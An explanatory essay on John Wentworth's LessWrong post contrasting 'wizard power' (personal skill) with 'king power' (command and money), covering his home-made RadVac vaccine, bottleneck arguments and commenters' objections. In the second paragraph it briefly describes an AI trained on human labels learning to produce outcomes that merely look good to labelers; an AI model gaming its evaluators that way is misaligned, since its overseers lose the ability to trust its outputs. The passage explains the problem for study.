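# John Wentworth's "Orienting Toward Wizard Power": mastering technology versus controlling people

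## The essay and where it came from

*Orienting Toward Wizard Power* is a short essay by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. He posted it on 8 May 2025 to LessWrong, a discussion site whose members write mostly about human reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. He contrasts wizard power, the ability to get things done through one's own skill and knowledge, with king power, the ability to get them done by directing, paying or influencing other people. Wentworth holds that most king power is fake, that social rewards push people toward it anyway, and that they would do better to build wizard power.

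AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth explains the difficulty with a deliberately naive plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad and a developer trains an AI to produce the good ones. The AI learns to produce whatever looks good to the labelers, and the harder it optimizes, the wider the gap grows between how good the outcomes look and how good they are. His own research concerns "natural abstractions", the idea that some summaries of a physical system suit it regardless of what mind is summarizing it. One example he uses, in *The Plan* (2025), is the energy of a gas. An episode of the podcast AXRP (2022) covers this research, which is still under way. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) describes a full-time job learning what Wentworth has been working on.

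### A missing part and a name for it

The essay is personal, and its argument comes late. Wentworth writes that for months he had felt that some core part of himself had gone missing. A few things still pointed to it, including the story of Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer who protected his family against smallpox in 1774, and a line from one of Wentworth's old posts about wanting a cure for aging more than a giant yacht. He also reflexively thought "no, it's a trap" whenever he saw a social incentive gradient (the direction in which praise, pay and status push a person's choices) leading toward managing more people or playing politics.

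The essay also came from Wentworth's memory of making RadVac, an open-source COVID-19 vaccine designed for self-experimenters, at home in early 2021. Four years later, he was asking what had happened to the guy who did that. *Making Vaccine* (2021) describes the work. Materials and equipment cost about $1,000, including some $850 for peptides, short pieces of the virus's proteins, which he ordered from a company that synthesizes them on request. Whether the vaccine protected him never became clear, and he expected a commercial one within about four months anyway, so he admitted that it was only arguably worth the money. He made it largely to form a habit. He gave his own response to the pandemic a D, because the design had appeared in his newsfeed in July 2020 and he had not noticed what it was until December. An A+ would have meant making his own tests and vaccine in the spring of 2020.

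Wentworth wanted a name for the missing part so that he could get it back. The name only had to summarize that part well enough for him to rebuild it. It did not have to be what he calls a "True Name", a mathematical formulation of a concept so exact that it holds up however hard someone optimizes against it. He had named two kinds of power half a year earlier in *Three Notions of Power* (2024), but neither name suited this purpose.

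The first was dominance, which he illustrated with Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Dominance ranks people, so if Bob backs down before Alice and Carol backs down before Bob, Carol will generally back down before Alice. The second was bargaining power, the ability to get things from others in trade, which in a large market reduces to a single number, money. He illustrated it with Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Systrom could buy a great deal but command almost nobody. Zhu Di had the opposite problem. Foreign envoys made a show of submitting to him and often went home with gifts worth more than those they had brought.

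Jesty was an example of a third kind of power, which in 2024 had only a clumsy label, "getting what you want". This kind of power cannot be measured on a single scale, since the ability to immunize a family does not convert into the ability to reverse aging. Dominance and bargaining power belong to kings, so in the 2025 essay Wentworth asked himself who would hold the power he wanted, if not a king, and answered that wizards would.

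Wentworth pictures a king as someone marching at the head of a parade that follows its own route, and who loses the parade if he turns off that route. A real wizard, in his sense, can weld, sew, write code, install plumbing or edit the genes of bacteria, or knows case law deeply. These skills are weaker than the magic in fantasy novels, and each is useful only for some problems, but they are never fake. Few people try hard to acquire them, so someone who does can get well ahead of the average. Wentworth's slogan is "Seek wizard power, not king power", because he thinks "the bottleneck is wizard power, not king power" for the things he most wants, a cure for aging and weekend trips to the moon.

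He then tried to live by it on a small scale. He wears out toothbrushes quickly, so he considered making a tougher one, which would take some computer-aided design (CAD), a one-off injection-molding job and research into bristle materials. An engineer who had worked on toothbrushes explained in the comments why this would go badly. Wentworth now thought he had been wrong in college to dismiss CAD as too much of a time sink. He also remembered a dream he had not thought of in two years, or perhaps four, of living in a warehouse with a wet lab, a machine shop, an atomic force microscope and maybe a small chip fab. He wanted other things he could not easily buy, starting with smart trousers that survive a washing machine, as well as a water-cooled air conditioner for the home and cheap decoration that was not bland.

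### The argument of 2020

The line about yachts and the reasoning behind the word "bottleneck" both come from *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, which Wentworth posted in November 2020. The 2025 essay mostly assumes that reasoning.

Wentworth built the essay from two pieces, the first of which is about the limits of orders and money. People mostly do what a US president tells them, but a president cannot order a virus to stop replicating. Jeff Bezos, then the richest man in the world by Wentworth's account, cannot buy a cure for cancer. Some set of orders would probably end an epidemic, and there is probably a way to turn a billion dollars into a cancer cure within five years. Someone alive may even know how. But thousands of other people also claim to know, many of them sincerely, and neither Bezos nor the president can tell who is right. Wentworth concludes that when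 non-experts cannot tell expertise from noise, "money cannot buy expertise".

The second piece is chemistry. The Haber process makes ammonia by combining one molecule of nitrogen with three of hydrogen, which yields two of ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Wentworth imagines making ammonia from a few grams of hydrogen and several tons of nitrogen. Because 3 grams of hydrogen react with only 14 grams of nitrogen, giving 17 grams of ammonia, nearly all the nitrogen is left over, and adding more would not increase the output. Hydrogen is the bottleneck, the input that limits production. Economists would say that the hydrogen constraint is taut and the nitrogen constraint slack. Wentworth's other example is a medieval book-maker who needs 12 sheepskins and 30 days of copying for each book. With 12 skins and thousands of hours of copyists' time, he can make only one book. If he had tens of thousands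 of skins, copying time might become the limit instead.

Together, the pieces argue that people with plenty of money and authority are limited by what those cannot buy, notably knowledge. Wentworth illustrates this with an anecdote about Louis XV of France, who was among the richest and most powerful people alive when he died of smallpox on 10 May 1774. That same year, Jesty infected his wife and children with cowpox, a much milder disease that he knew made milkmaids immune to smallpox. Many healers would have offered the king protection, but in Wentworth's telling he had no way to tell which method worked.

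English doctors already sold variolation, a deliberate infection with smallpox itself, so Wentworth is wrong to write in *Three Notions of Power* that there was no market for immunization against smallpox. McGill University's account of how vaccination began describes a West Country doctor, John Fewster, who practiced an improved form of variolation and learned about cowpox from a farmer whose skin had failed to react to the procedure. So money could buy some protection, and farmers were already talking about cowpox, the safer alternative. The king's death is therefore poor evidence that nobody could have sold him immunity. It fits better with the narrower claim that a buyer who lacks knowledge may not recognize the right thing when it is offered.

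Wentworth thought that knowledge becomes the limit surprisingly soon, at an annual income in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. With that much, he thought he could probably get the right cancer experiments done if he knew which ones they were. He had already acted on this idea two years earlier, when he quit a well-paid job as a data scientist to spend his time learning. He wanted knowledge that would lead to more knowledge, as a capital asset produces more money. A researcher learns almost nothing from testing a random molecule against cancer and seeing it fail. Finding out that X affects Z only through Y is more useful, because every later study of Y and Z can ignore X. General tools are even more useful, and he mentions that understanding capacitors also helped him understand the charged membranes of cells.

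One reader of the 2020 essay noticed that it makes a weak claim, that things money cannot buy *can* become the bottleneck, and a strong claim, that past some level of wealth, knowledge is the usual bottleneck or the only one. The ammonia example illustrates the weak claim but doesn't support the strong one. A reviewer from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had at first dismissed the post for this reason, since almost anything is the bottleneck in some situation, but later used its title about a dozen times in arguments about careers and strategy.

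Another reader objected to the analogy, arguing that surplus nitrogen does nothing, while surplus money buys more attempts. A billionaire can "throw a lot more darts at the dartboard" by funding labs with old equipment and projects that nobody else will support. Wentworth had anticipated this objection in the essay, where he called the approach "spray and pray" and thought it unpromising in a world with so many possible things to try. His answer is good if the funder picks projects at random, but weaker if the funder can hire people who are good at choosing what to try. Hiring them depends on whether an outsider can recognize such people, which is the question the argument started with.

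A person who sets out to learn alone faces the same difficulty. If thousands of people sincerely but wrongly believe they have expertise, the greatest risk of Wentworth's strategy, as one commenter put it, is becoming one of them. Another commenter thought money was a useful test because it is hard to fake, and knowledge that never earns anything may not be knowledge. Making a toothbrush or a pair of trousers is a cruder test, since the maker can soon see whether it holds together, which isn't possible with research into aging.

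### The community he wished for

By 2025 Wentworth wanted people to learn with. The announcement of LessOnline, a conference for the LessWrong community, had not excited him, and he listed activities that would have. People would sew their own trousers, design and 3D-print a simple object, or take apart and reassemble a small combustion engine. They might spend a day or two building a simple fusion device, learning to work with vacuums and high voltage along the way. He was fine with sessions on websites and neural nets as long as they did not make up 95% of the program. Several of his ideas involved no tools, such as cramming for the bar exam in a group where nobody had been to law school, or reading everything published that day in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and notices.

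The essay ends with a larger wish, for a community that could have made its own COVID vaccine in March 2020 and, by the end of April, finished a 100-person challenge trial, in which volunteers agree to be exposed to the virus. This is close to the standard for an A+ in Wentworth's 2021 post, though there he applied it only to himself.

Commenters told Wentworth that much of this already existed. They named summer camps and, above all, hackerspaces, the shared workshops where hobbyists pool their tools. Wentworth agreed that these were an obvious place to look but said they felt off because they were trying to be amateur spaces and did not practice "full professional-grade work". A software engineer answered that amateur work was the point. Professional standards take systems, time and "frankly, king power", the engineer said, whereas a beginner learns by making something small and bad, then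 something slightly less bad.

A commenter on Wentworth's side of the argument called this wrong in an important way. The commenter argued that many hobbyists write small programs for years without improving because they never try to meet a professional standard, and that a single summer internship on a real development team does more for a person's code. The engineer was not persuaded, having interviewed many graduates and found most of them nearly useless. Someone else recalled a speaker at a hacker congress who had cracked Taiwan's electronic payment system because he had nothing better to do on holiday. Another complaint was that rent and equipment are expensive, so most hackerspaces are cramped rooms full of junk hardware.

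These anecdotes do not settle whether amateurs improve. The internship is an awkward example for Wentworth's side, though. An intern has a team with standards and somebody to enforce them, which a lone hobbyist lacks, and that is more or less what the engineer meant by king power.

### Reception

LessWrong's moderators curated the essay, which is how they recommend a post to the whole readership. The moderator who announced it gave his own explanation for why people neglect wizard power. He argued that in a rich economy, buying IKEA furniture is a better use of time than building a table, so people get used to exchanging money for things, pursue power by seeking more money, and end up choosing only from what someone is selling.

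On 11 July 2025, Wentworth's LessWrong profile (johnswentworth) listed the essay with 542 points, the site's weighted count of votes, and 146 comments. In early February 2026 it was sixth in the site's ranking of 2025 posts, with 575 points and 148 comments. The latest count, from June 2026, is 591 points.

Other writers have since taken up the term. *On the Aesthetic of Wizard Power*, a LessWrong reply from December 2025, observes that Wentworth describes his two categories "primarily by example". *A Taxonomy of Wizard Power*, a blog post from April 2026, tries to sort such power into types.

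## What counts as wizard power and what counts as king power

Wentworth never defines either power. *Orienting Toward Wizard Power* has a list of skills and a picture of a king at the head of a parade, so readers had to work out the difference themselves. One guessed that kings have power over people and wizards have power over everything else. Someone corrected this, replying that kings have power because they can outsource to other people, while wizards have it "in their own right". That is the most exact statement in the discussion, and it fits what Wentworth had written half a year earlier.

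Dominance and bargaining power, the two kinds of king power in *Three Notions of Power*, are both ways of getting other people to do things. The essay also explains why there is a third kind of power, which Wentworth later called wizard power. If markets were fully efficient, nobody would gain by doing a job personally, because they could do just as well by earning money some other way and paying for the result. Wizard power is separate only because real markets are not fully efficient, and some steps have no seller that a buyer could recognize.

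His label for the third kind of power, "getting what you want", was too broad to define wizard power, because it would make dictators the greatest wizards. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a similar problem in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. A definition of wizard power has to restrict how people get what they want, as the phrase "in their own right" does.

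It is still far from a True Name. Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* illustrates a True Name with an example from secure electronics. An engineer wants a device's stray radio signal to carry no information about its internal signals. Zero correlation is not enough. Suppose an internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the radio signal is its square. The correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows the internal signal is 0. Mutual information is zero only when neither signal carries any information about the other, so if the engineer gets it to zero, no statistical method can recover anything about the internal signal from the radio signal.

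Wentworth says he has True Names for dominance and bargaining power, but his account of dominance seems to fall short of his own standard. He wants a True Name to come with mathematical and empirical proof that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect. For dominance, he offers only an observed regularity in who backs down to whom. One reader of the 2024 essay preferred to define dominance as the ability to make credible threats, with backing down as the usual sign of it. Wizard power is even harder to formalize because it has no single scale. Wentworth suggested that skill at problems nobody understands yet might be an exception, since those problems may have enough in common for a person to specialize in them.

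### Lawyers, athletes and artificers

One commenter disliked the name because wizards do not weld or sew, and proposed "artificer power" instead. Wentworth rejected the change, answering that making things happens to be the branch of wizardry that today's world has developed furthest. Competent doctors have plenty of wizard power unrelated to making things, and so do lawyers, pilots, special-operations soldiers and athletes.

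The commenter then asked whether a strong or dexterous person has more of this power than a weak or clumsy one, all else equal. Wentworth called that "a straightforward yes". Strength is narrow, and he is more interested in flexible powers, but he does not make knowledge part of the idea, though it is usually what a person needs. So a definition that mentions only skill and knowledge leaves out strength and dexterity, which he wants to include.

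Legal skill is harder to classify than welding, because a legal argument works only if a judge acts on it. Wentworth still counts deep knowledge of case law as wizard power, along with knowledge of how a bureaucracy is structured. One of his suggestions for people worried about AI was to become a "bureaucracy wizard" and get some effective regulations made. He also lists three skills that work only on people: nonviolent communication, pickup artistry and circling, a group practice in which people talk about how they are experiencing one another in the moment.

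Wizard power can include power over people. It differs from king power in whose skill is used to get the result. A lawyer who wins a motion knew which precedent to cite, while the client only had to know whom to hire.

The client example also shows that money counts as king power. Wentworth includes money only indirectly, by listing bargaining power, and readers need to know from *Three Notions of Power* that bargaining power is mostly money. The LessWrong moderator who recommended the essay remarked that Wentworth does not list having resources, and was unsure whether it was part of king power or another kind of power.

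### Napoleon and Dave

Another commenter thought Wentworth was wrong to limit wizardry to science and engineering, and gave two examples. The first was Napoleon, an emperor who set the direction of the people he led instead of only marching at their head. The commenter considered him a wizard, a "sociological engineer" who had turned France into a kind of machine for carrying out his own vision. The second was Dave, an invented character who knows CAD, can program, and leads the team creating the newest iPhone at Apple. The commenter classed Dave as something like a bureaucrat, high in king power, because he doesn't decide what he creates.

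If king power means outsourcing, neither verdict on Napoleon is right. He had king power, because other people did the marching and the fighting, and the fact that the parade followed him is evidence that this power was real. He presumably had wizard power too, since planning a campaign and talking people into joining it were skills of his own.

Dave has the same CAD and programming skills at Apple as he would in his garage, and as team lead he has some king power over his team. But he has no say in the goal, which limits his freedom without making him less skilled. Labeling wizard power "getting what you want" would imply that he has less of it, since he gets what Apple wants, and this is another reason to drop that label. Someone else in the thread proposed "wiseman power" for the ability to judge what is worth doing at all, such as whether to make a toothbrush or buy one. Dave may well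 have that judgment but lack the authority to act on it.

### Creating, allocating and believing

Some readers distinguished the two kinds of power by their effects. One proposed that wizards create and kings allocate. Wizards can mostly work without interfering with each other, so their results add up. Kings compete for the same followers, so adding more kings does not increase their total power. The commenter granted that the strongest individuals are kings, and that kings can create indirectly, by building schools or redirecting effort that people were wasting on fighting each other.

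A reply pointed to the managers at Costco, the American warehouse chain. None has total authority, but each decides where some of the resources go, and together their decisions create a supply chain that brings more prosperity than farmers could alone. Someone else guessed that the number of kings needed to coordinate wizards grows with the logarithm of the number of wizards, so each tenfold increase in wizards would require the same number of extra kings.

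The Costco reply shows that allocating can create value. The proposal also fits some wizards poorly. Wentworth counts litigators and special-operations soldiers as wizards, but a litigator often wins exactly what the other party loses, and such a soldier may create nothing. Whether someone creates or allocates is therefore a poor guide to which power they have, though the distinction may describe what the two powers tend to do for a society.

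Another commenter asked what would survive if everyone stopped believing in it. A king would immediately lose his power and banknotes their value, but someone who could make a vaccine would still be able to. The commenter treated this as a matter of degree, with money less secure than physical materials and social status less secure than abilities.

This helps explain why Wentworth distrusts king power, but it misclassifies the lawyer, because case law is useless in a country that has stopped believing in its courts. The commenter also noted that wizards can lose their power as suddenly as a king in the French Revolution, for example when a microchip maker has to sell the lithography machine to pay the rent.

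### A grid of archetypes

*On the Aesthetic of Wizard Power* has the most elaborate proposal. Because it is about what makes a character seem like a wizard, it treats films and fantasy novels as direct evidence.

The first distinction comes from Wentworth's earlier essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, which separates inherent power from power that other people grant. A billionaire's power is mostly granted, because bank accounts and companies respond to his password or signature. A hacker can sometimes get access without anyone granting it. Wentworth admits that the boundary is murky, since a bank password is also knowledge in somebody's head.

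The second division comes from *Army of the Dead*, a film in which a team tries to rob a vault under a Las Vegas full of zombies. Almost everyone on the team is a fighter of some sort, but the safecracker, Ludwig Dieter, has never fired a gun. Even working together, the others could make no progress on the safe. The writer considers Dieter a wizard because he has options that other people cannot see, whereas a warrior reliably chooses well among the options that everyone can see. The grid lists the warrior's ability as general and the wizard's as arcane, with a third column for knowledge so specialized that it is rarely useful.

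| | General | Arcane | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Granted** | Prince | Priest | King |
| **Intrinsic** | Warrior | Wizard | Sage |

A prince, such as Aragorn in *The Lord of the Rings*, combines all-round competence with a rightful claim to wealth and armies. A priest, as in the game Dungeons & Dragons, works wonders with power borrowed from a god. Sages include most pure mathematicians, whose skills have little practical use. The writer classes kings as "obscure" because they know a lot about court politics, which is useful only to someone with a court. King and wizard therefore differ in both row and column, and the writer concludes that Wentworth's axis "is really a diagonal".

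The conclusion depends on which column the king belongs in, and the writer says they are unsure about that. If the king moved one column to the left, the line between king and wizard would be vertical. The columns also fit Wentworth's own examples poorly. Millions of people can sew, and a sprinter does what most people can do, only faster. In the comments, the writer explained that they meant wizard power to be the ability or propensity to collect arcane knowledge, which would exclude the sprinter.

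The writer calls lawyers "warrior-priests", and the priestly half suggests that what lawyers know differs from what they are permitted to do, which Wentworth passes over. A lawyer's knowledge of precedent is wizard power because it is intrinsic, but the right to appear in court is not, because it is granted and a bar association can take it away.

*A Taxonomy of Wizard Power*, the April 2026 blog post, stays closer to Wentworth. It describes wizard power as power that need not depend much on other people or social structures, except when people are its target. Its seven aspects include crafting, maintenance, prediction and "fingersnaps", which are feats such as card tricks that look impossible to an unprepared observer. To count, the power must also produce a result that most people could not or would not have produced. This last condition is about how rare the power is, which is a separate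 question from whose power it is.

### "Power to" and "power over"

One commenter restated Wentworth's idea using two French words for power, following the novelist Alain Damasio. *Puissance* is an intrinsic ability to act, like the power of a turbine, while *pouvoir* always relies on others, as a king's does. Political theorists writing in English seem to make the same distinction between "power to", the ability to bring something about, and "power over", the ability to get other people to do or accept something. Peter Morriss treats power as primarily "power to". Max Weber's definition, which Athenarium's *The rule of three* quotes, is a standard example of "power over". He defines power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his will "despite resistance".

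The distinction between "power over" and "power to" does not match Wentworth's distinction between king power and wizard power. "Power over" is about whom a power acts on, while Wentworth's distinction is about whose ability produces the result. A skilled negotiator has power over people and is also a wizard. Someone who buys a toothbrush uses king power, in the form of money, but overcomes no resistance because the shop is glad to sell. "Power to" is also broader than wizard power, because a king who can order others to build a bridge has the power to get a bridge.

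Wentworth's list of kinds of king power omits persuasion, which political theorists also treat as a form of power. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, whom Athenarium summarizes, named three instruments of power: the threat of punishment, the promise of reward, and "conditioned" power, which works by changing what people believe. The first two correspond roughly to Wentworth's dominance and bargaining power. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, gives conditioned power particular weight, arguing that people can exercise power by shaping what others want, so that no open conflict ever arises. A founder whose staff work late because they believe in the product relies more on conditioned power than on rank or pay. This is still king power because the staff do the work.

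The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination and Wentworth also object to power for different reasons. The entry's objection is moral, since dominated people typically have cause for resentment. Wentworth objects that king power often fails to get its holder anything.

### Steps rather than people

Wizards rely on other people all the time, which makes the distinction harder to draw. As one commenter put it, they depend on structures that king power built. Even RadVac, Wentworth's model case, needed a company to synthesize the peptides. If relying on anyone else's work disqualified a project, hardly anything except wilderness survival would count as wizard power. One reader did recommend starting there, by learning to find food, make tools from trash and build a shelter, arguing that power is more real the less it depends on outside conditions.

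Wentworth's distinction works better for the separate steps of a project than for whole projects or people. A person has wizard power over a step when the skill, knowledge or strength that gets it done is their own, and king power when it belongs to someone they can command, pay or persuade. Wentworth used king power when he bought the peptides for his vaccine and wizard power when he mixed it himself. Napoleon, Dave and the lawyer can each have some of both.

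## Is power over people mostly fake, and is skill the better thing to seek?

Wentworth never sets his case out as a formal argument, but the slogan of *Orienting Toward Wizard Power* rests on four claims:

1. Most king power is fake.
2. Wizard power is never fake.
3. Social incentives push people toward king power, so few people try hard to gain wizard power, and anyone who does can get well ahead.
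4. The bottleneck for great goals, such as a cure for aging, is wizard power.

He concludes that people should seek wizard power and not king power.

The claim that skill is the bottleneck matters most. If a lack of skill is holding up a cure for aging, then someone who wants the cure has a reason to build skill even if kings are as powerful as they look. Without that claim, the other claims show at most that skill is dependable and neglected, which isn't enough to make it the better thing to seek.

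### The parade and the bank

The marchers in Wentworth's parade may desert their leader because they don't want to leave their route, or because they don't know how to get where the leader wants to go. He explains the second problem in terms of markets. If a king asks for something that nobody sells yet, nobody will know how to get it, and the king won't know what to tell people to do.

He also compares king power to money in a bank. A bank keeps only a fraction of its deposits on hand, but each customer can still withdraw their money because customers rarely all want it at once, and insurers step in if they do. Wentworth thinks a leader's authority is like an account at a bank without those protections. It looks large, but turns out to be smaller when the leader tries to use it for something unusual.

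Several readers thought it went too far to call power over people mostly fake, since kings do start wars and collect taxes. If a king and his kingdom want the same things, though, how can anyone tell whether he imposed his values on it or it picked him, from many possible kings, because he already shared them? The reply was that his power is real either way, much as a person can choose freely even if someone else can predict the choice. But a king who has to worry about assassination has less power, because he has fewer options. Asking how many options a ruler has is a better test than asking who leads the parade, and by that test power can be more or less fake.

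Another reader applied Wentworth's standard to both kings and wizards, arguing that a king who can lead a parade only along its existing route is weak, as is a wizard who can make only what they have seen others make. If so, the parade example shows that many leaders are bad at leading, not that leadership is fake.

The objection about coordination goes further. Coordinating many people's efforts is hard, and good leaders are valuable because they can do it. The commenter who raised this pointed out that Wentworth had described coordination as a scarce resource in an earlier series of posts. By the reasoning of his 2020 essay, a scarce resource is worth acquiring.

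How much a leader adds also depends on how much individuals differ in ability. One commenter argued that wizards win where one person can do as much as hundreds or thousands of others, as in many fantasy stories, and that kings win where ability varies little, as in the real world. The commenter guessed that even the best unarmed fighter could not beat more than ten average men at once. An engineer in the thread gave a similar figure for technical work, estimating that skill cuts production time by at most a factor of about ten. If those estimates are right, it is usually easier to pay a team than to become the expert.

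These estimates suit work in which people's efforts add up. Ten more fighters make a stronger force, but a thousand physicians who had never heard of cowpox could not have done what Benjamin Jesty did. Solving a problem like his depends on knowing the answer, and no ratio describes the difference between people who know it and people who don't.

A defender of king power argued that it is real and can bring about technical progress, but conceded that its results are harder to check, partly because people in social settings often have reasons to hide failure. A manager may go for years without learning that a project was never going to work. This concession seems to me the best version of Wentworth's claim. "Most king power is hard to verify" is weaker than "most king power is fake", but it is easier to defend and still gives people a reason to be wary.

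### Did the vaccine work?

Wentworth writes that wizard power is "always 100% real". His best example, the RadVac vaccine, is a good test of that claim because he tried to find out whether the vaccine worked and published the results.

He had warned in *Making Vaccine* that the easiest test, a commercial blood test for antibodies, was not very good, because an inhaled vaccine might produce immunity only in the lining of the nose and airways. A positive result would show that the vaccine worked, but a negative one would be only weak evidence that it didn't. He and his girlfriend had both tested negative before they started.

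They tested negative again in February 2021, as he reported in *RadVac Commercial Antibody Test Results*. The test looked for antibodies to the spike protein on the surface of the virus. Because of delivery delays, their first three doses, the ones he mainly wanted to test, contained only one ingredient based on that protein. They also had their blood drawn too early to learn much about the later doses.

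Before the test, Wentworth estimated about a 75% chance that the vaccine worked, and about a 25% chance that a commercial test would come back positive for most people who had taken three complete doses. Suppose that only a working vaccine can produce a positive result. Then in 100 cases, the vaccine works in 75, and 25 of those test positive. A negative result rules out those 25, which leaves 50 working vaccines in 75 cases, or 67%, within Wentworth's own revised estimate of 60–70%. Since his doses were incomplete, the chance of a positive result was below 25%, and the negative result should have lowered his estimate even less.

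A commenter who had discussed the evidence with the RadVac team said the result was no surprise. The team had tried commercial tests and never got a positive. They cared little about antibody levels in the blood, because the vaccine was not mainly meant to raise them. Another commenter argued that Wentworth should have checked exactly what the test could detect before running it. The commenter added that if Wentworth had recently caught COVID without noticing, he would have tested positive and taken the infection as evidence that the vaccine worked.

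A month later, in *Another RadVac Testing Update*, Wentworth described nine antibody tests he had run at home. Two of the runs were encouraging, but he could not get consistent results, and samples that should have been negative sometimes looked strongly positive. His confidence still rose to about 90%, because his nose had been congested for a couple of days after several doses, and again after he inhaled the active ingredients alone.

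Readers asked whether this could be a placebo effect. Wentworth tried plain water, which did nothing, but he knew what he was inhaling each time. He conceded that others should be less convinced than he was. He also recognized that an immune response to fragments of the virus might not carry over to the virus itself.

The team's later evidence was less encouraging. An outside group had injected people with a version of the vaccine from about the same design stage as Wentworth's. Only a minority of those with no existing immunity had an immune response, and the team substantially redesigned the vaccine. This makes 90% look too high, though it doesn't show that Wentworth's doses failed, because he inhaled the vaccine rather than injecting it. He caught COVID in May 2022, about 15 months after the RadVac doses and 13 months after a commercial vaccine, and said it was unclear how much RadVac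 had helped.

This wizard power was real in the sense that the skill exists, since Wentworth followed a technical protocol and made what it described. A king's power is real in the same sense, because people do carry out many of his orders. A harder standard is whether the power achieves its aim, and nobody has shown that Wentworth's did. Wizard power looks always real and king power mostly fake only if we hold the wizard to the easier standard and the king to the harder one.

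Still, Wentworth understood his test well enough to predict that a negative result would mean little, whereas a king who had bought the same vaccine might have thrown it away or trusted it completely. Skill helps people notice when they have failed, but it doesn't guarantee that they will notice. One researcher in the comments, who shared Wentworth's dream of tinkering in many fields, worried about only playing at being a wizard, half-understanding each field and starting projects that any expert could see were hopeless.

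### Who gets rewarded

Wentworth writes that social incentives "almost always" push people toward king power. The chair of a hobby association reported the opposite. The law requires the association to have a chair and nobody else wants the post, so the chair stays mostly out of duty and would happily give it up. Members would rather relax or work on their own skills, and they admire people who are good at things. Someone else added that openly seeking power over others makes people wary, at least in communities like LessWrong.

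It is easy to argue for skill over power in a hobby club, because the chair gets chores and very little authority. In a company, though, a promotion to management usually brings more pay and more say over other people. The incentives Wentworth describes are probably strong in some places and weak or reversed in others. Neither he nor his critics offer evidence beyond personal experience.

It is also unclear whether skill is neglected. The engineer who estimated the gains from skill thought that wizard power is abundant but hard to see, because skilled people, unlike leaders, do not need an audience, and gave the defense industry as an example. Someone who compares themselves with the people they hear about may wrongly conclude that hardly anyone has such skills.

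Wentworth returned to these incentives in a November 2025 essay, arguing that people play status games when they are already out of the running for the top prizes, a position he called the "losers' bracket". His main example was the *Forbes* list of the world's richest people. He predicted that practically nobody on it had got there by climbing a big company's hierarchy, and that they had all founded companies, inherited money or both. He thought admission to top universities works similarly. A few applicants have done such extraordinary things that admitting them is an obvious choice, while the rest look alike and compete through small advantages.

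Even if he is right about the list, it is strange evidence for seeking wizard power. Most founders on it became rich by building organizations, and their money gives them bargaining power, one of the two kinds of power that Wentworth assigns to kings. The list suggests that office politics is a bad way to become a billionaire, but it provides little evidence about whether a technical skill like welding is a better way.

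Readers of that essay found other problems. Most startups fail, so a middle manager may be more likely than a founder to end up fairly rich. Many successful founders had also held senior jobs in other people's companies first. And even heads of state spend much of their time on politics. One reader brought up the physicists who worked out how to build nuclear weapons. Their idea still required money, labor and materials, and they did not end up controlling the bombs.

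Wentworth might reply to the last point that he never promised control. He argues in the same essay that political games can only get people things that others already have, and that the best things are ones nobody can make yet. The physicists did make something new, but many of them also cared how others used it, and people who care about that need some king power as well.

### One person or many

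The strong reading of *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* is that knowledge is usually the bottleneck for people with enough money. The claim about the bottleneck depends on that being true, at least for aging and trips to the moon.

Even if it is, it doesn't follow that any particular person should try to supply the missing knowledge. A commenter from Redwood Research, which studies how to reduce the risks of deploying powerful AI, made this point most clearly. The commenter agreed that these goals need new technology, and that humanity as a whole therefore lacks wizard power, but called it "absurd" to say that the best way for one person to help was to learn every relevant field. The commenter thought that people should specialize, and that the few who do learn a bit of everything would mostly be useful for deciding which problems deserve effort, rather than for solving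 any one of them.

Wentworth replied that he had read a fair amount of aging research and still thought the best way to make a cure more likely was to "personally learn all of the scientific fields relevant". He thought the same about trips to the moon and tiny dragons, with somewhat less confidence.

The Redwood commenter answered that this might be good advice for Wentworth, who is unusually good at learning widely and enjoys it, but expected most of the credit for curing aging to go to narrow specialists. Much of the rest would go to people who used broad knowledge to improve the overall strategy. That work depends on management and coordination, so the generalist would be most useful as a sort of king.

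Wentworth gave no reasons in the thread for his view of aging, but the 2020 essay suggests one. If outsiders cannot tell real experts from sincere but mistaken ones, a person who knows only one field cannot judge work in the others, and may never notice that two of them each contain half of the same answer. That is a good reason for some people to learn several fields. Whether they need to learn all of them depends on how the causes of aging fit together, which is still unknown.

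Another reader suggested starting from the problem instead. Someone who wants to cure aging could find patients, perhaps pets, work out why each one is aging, and try to fix it, learning whatever each case required. This keeps Wentworth's emphasis on hands-on skill but drops the plan to master the fields first. Wentworth told a reader who was trying to avoid learning things at random that wizard powers are less interchangeable than king power, so "it's all the more important to pick carefully".

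### The toothbrush

The toothbrush that Wentworth wanted to make is a small enough goal to show where the bottleneck was.

The engineer who replied had spent two years as the lead mechanical engineer on an electric toothbrush that cleaned the whole mouth at once. The hard part was attaching the bristles (tufting). In 2010 or 2011, the smallest order manufacturers would take was 100,000, and there was no established way to make just a few. The engineer's team built its one working prototype by pulling bundles of bristles out of ordinary toothbrushes and gluing them in by hand. The next step would have been a trial run of a few thousand, which would have needed a couple of million dollars of custom tooling. The product never reached the market.

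This team had the skill that Wentworth lacked, and it got stuck on money and scale.

Elsewhere in the thread, Wentworth argued that mass production favors tools that make one thing as cheaply as possible. Making an item with a 3D printer or a computer-controlled cutting (CNC) machine costs more, but the same machine can make many different items. He thought someone who wants personal wizard power should learn these more flexible tools. He also thought it more useful to know how to design for several production methods than to know how to run one machine.

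That is sensible advice about what to learn, and following it would probably enable him to make a handle. He still couldn't add the bristles, because nobody had a good small-scale method for tufting, which was the engineer's difficulty.

Other readers doubted that he should want the toothbrush. Brushing hard can wear down enamel and make gums recede, and a tougher brush could make this worse. Electric toothbrushes that warn people when they press too hard cost less than $50. One reader saw the episode as an example of how "reality squashes wizards", because a problem can have more relevant details than one person can keep track of.

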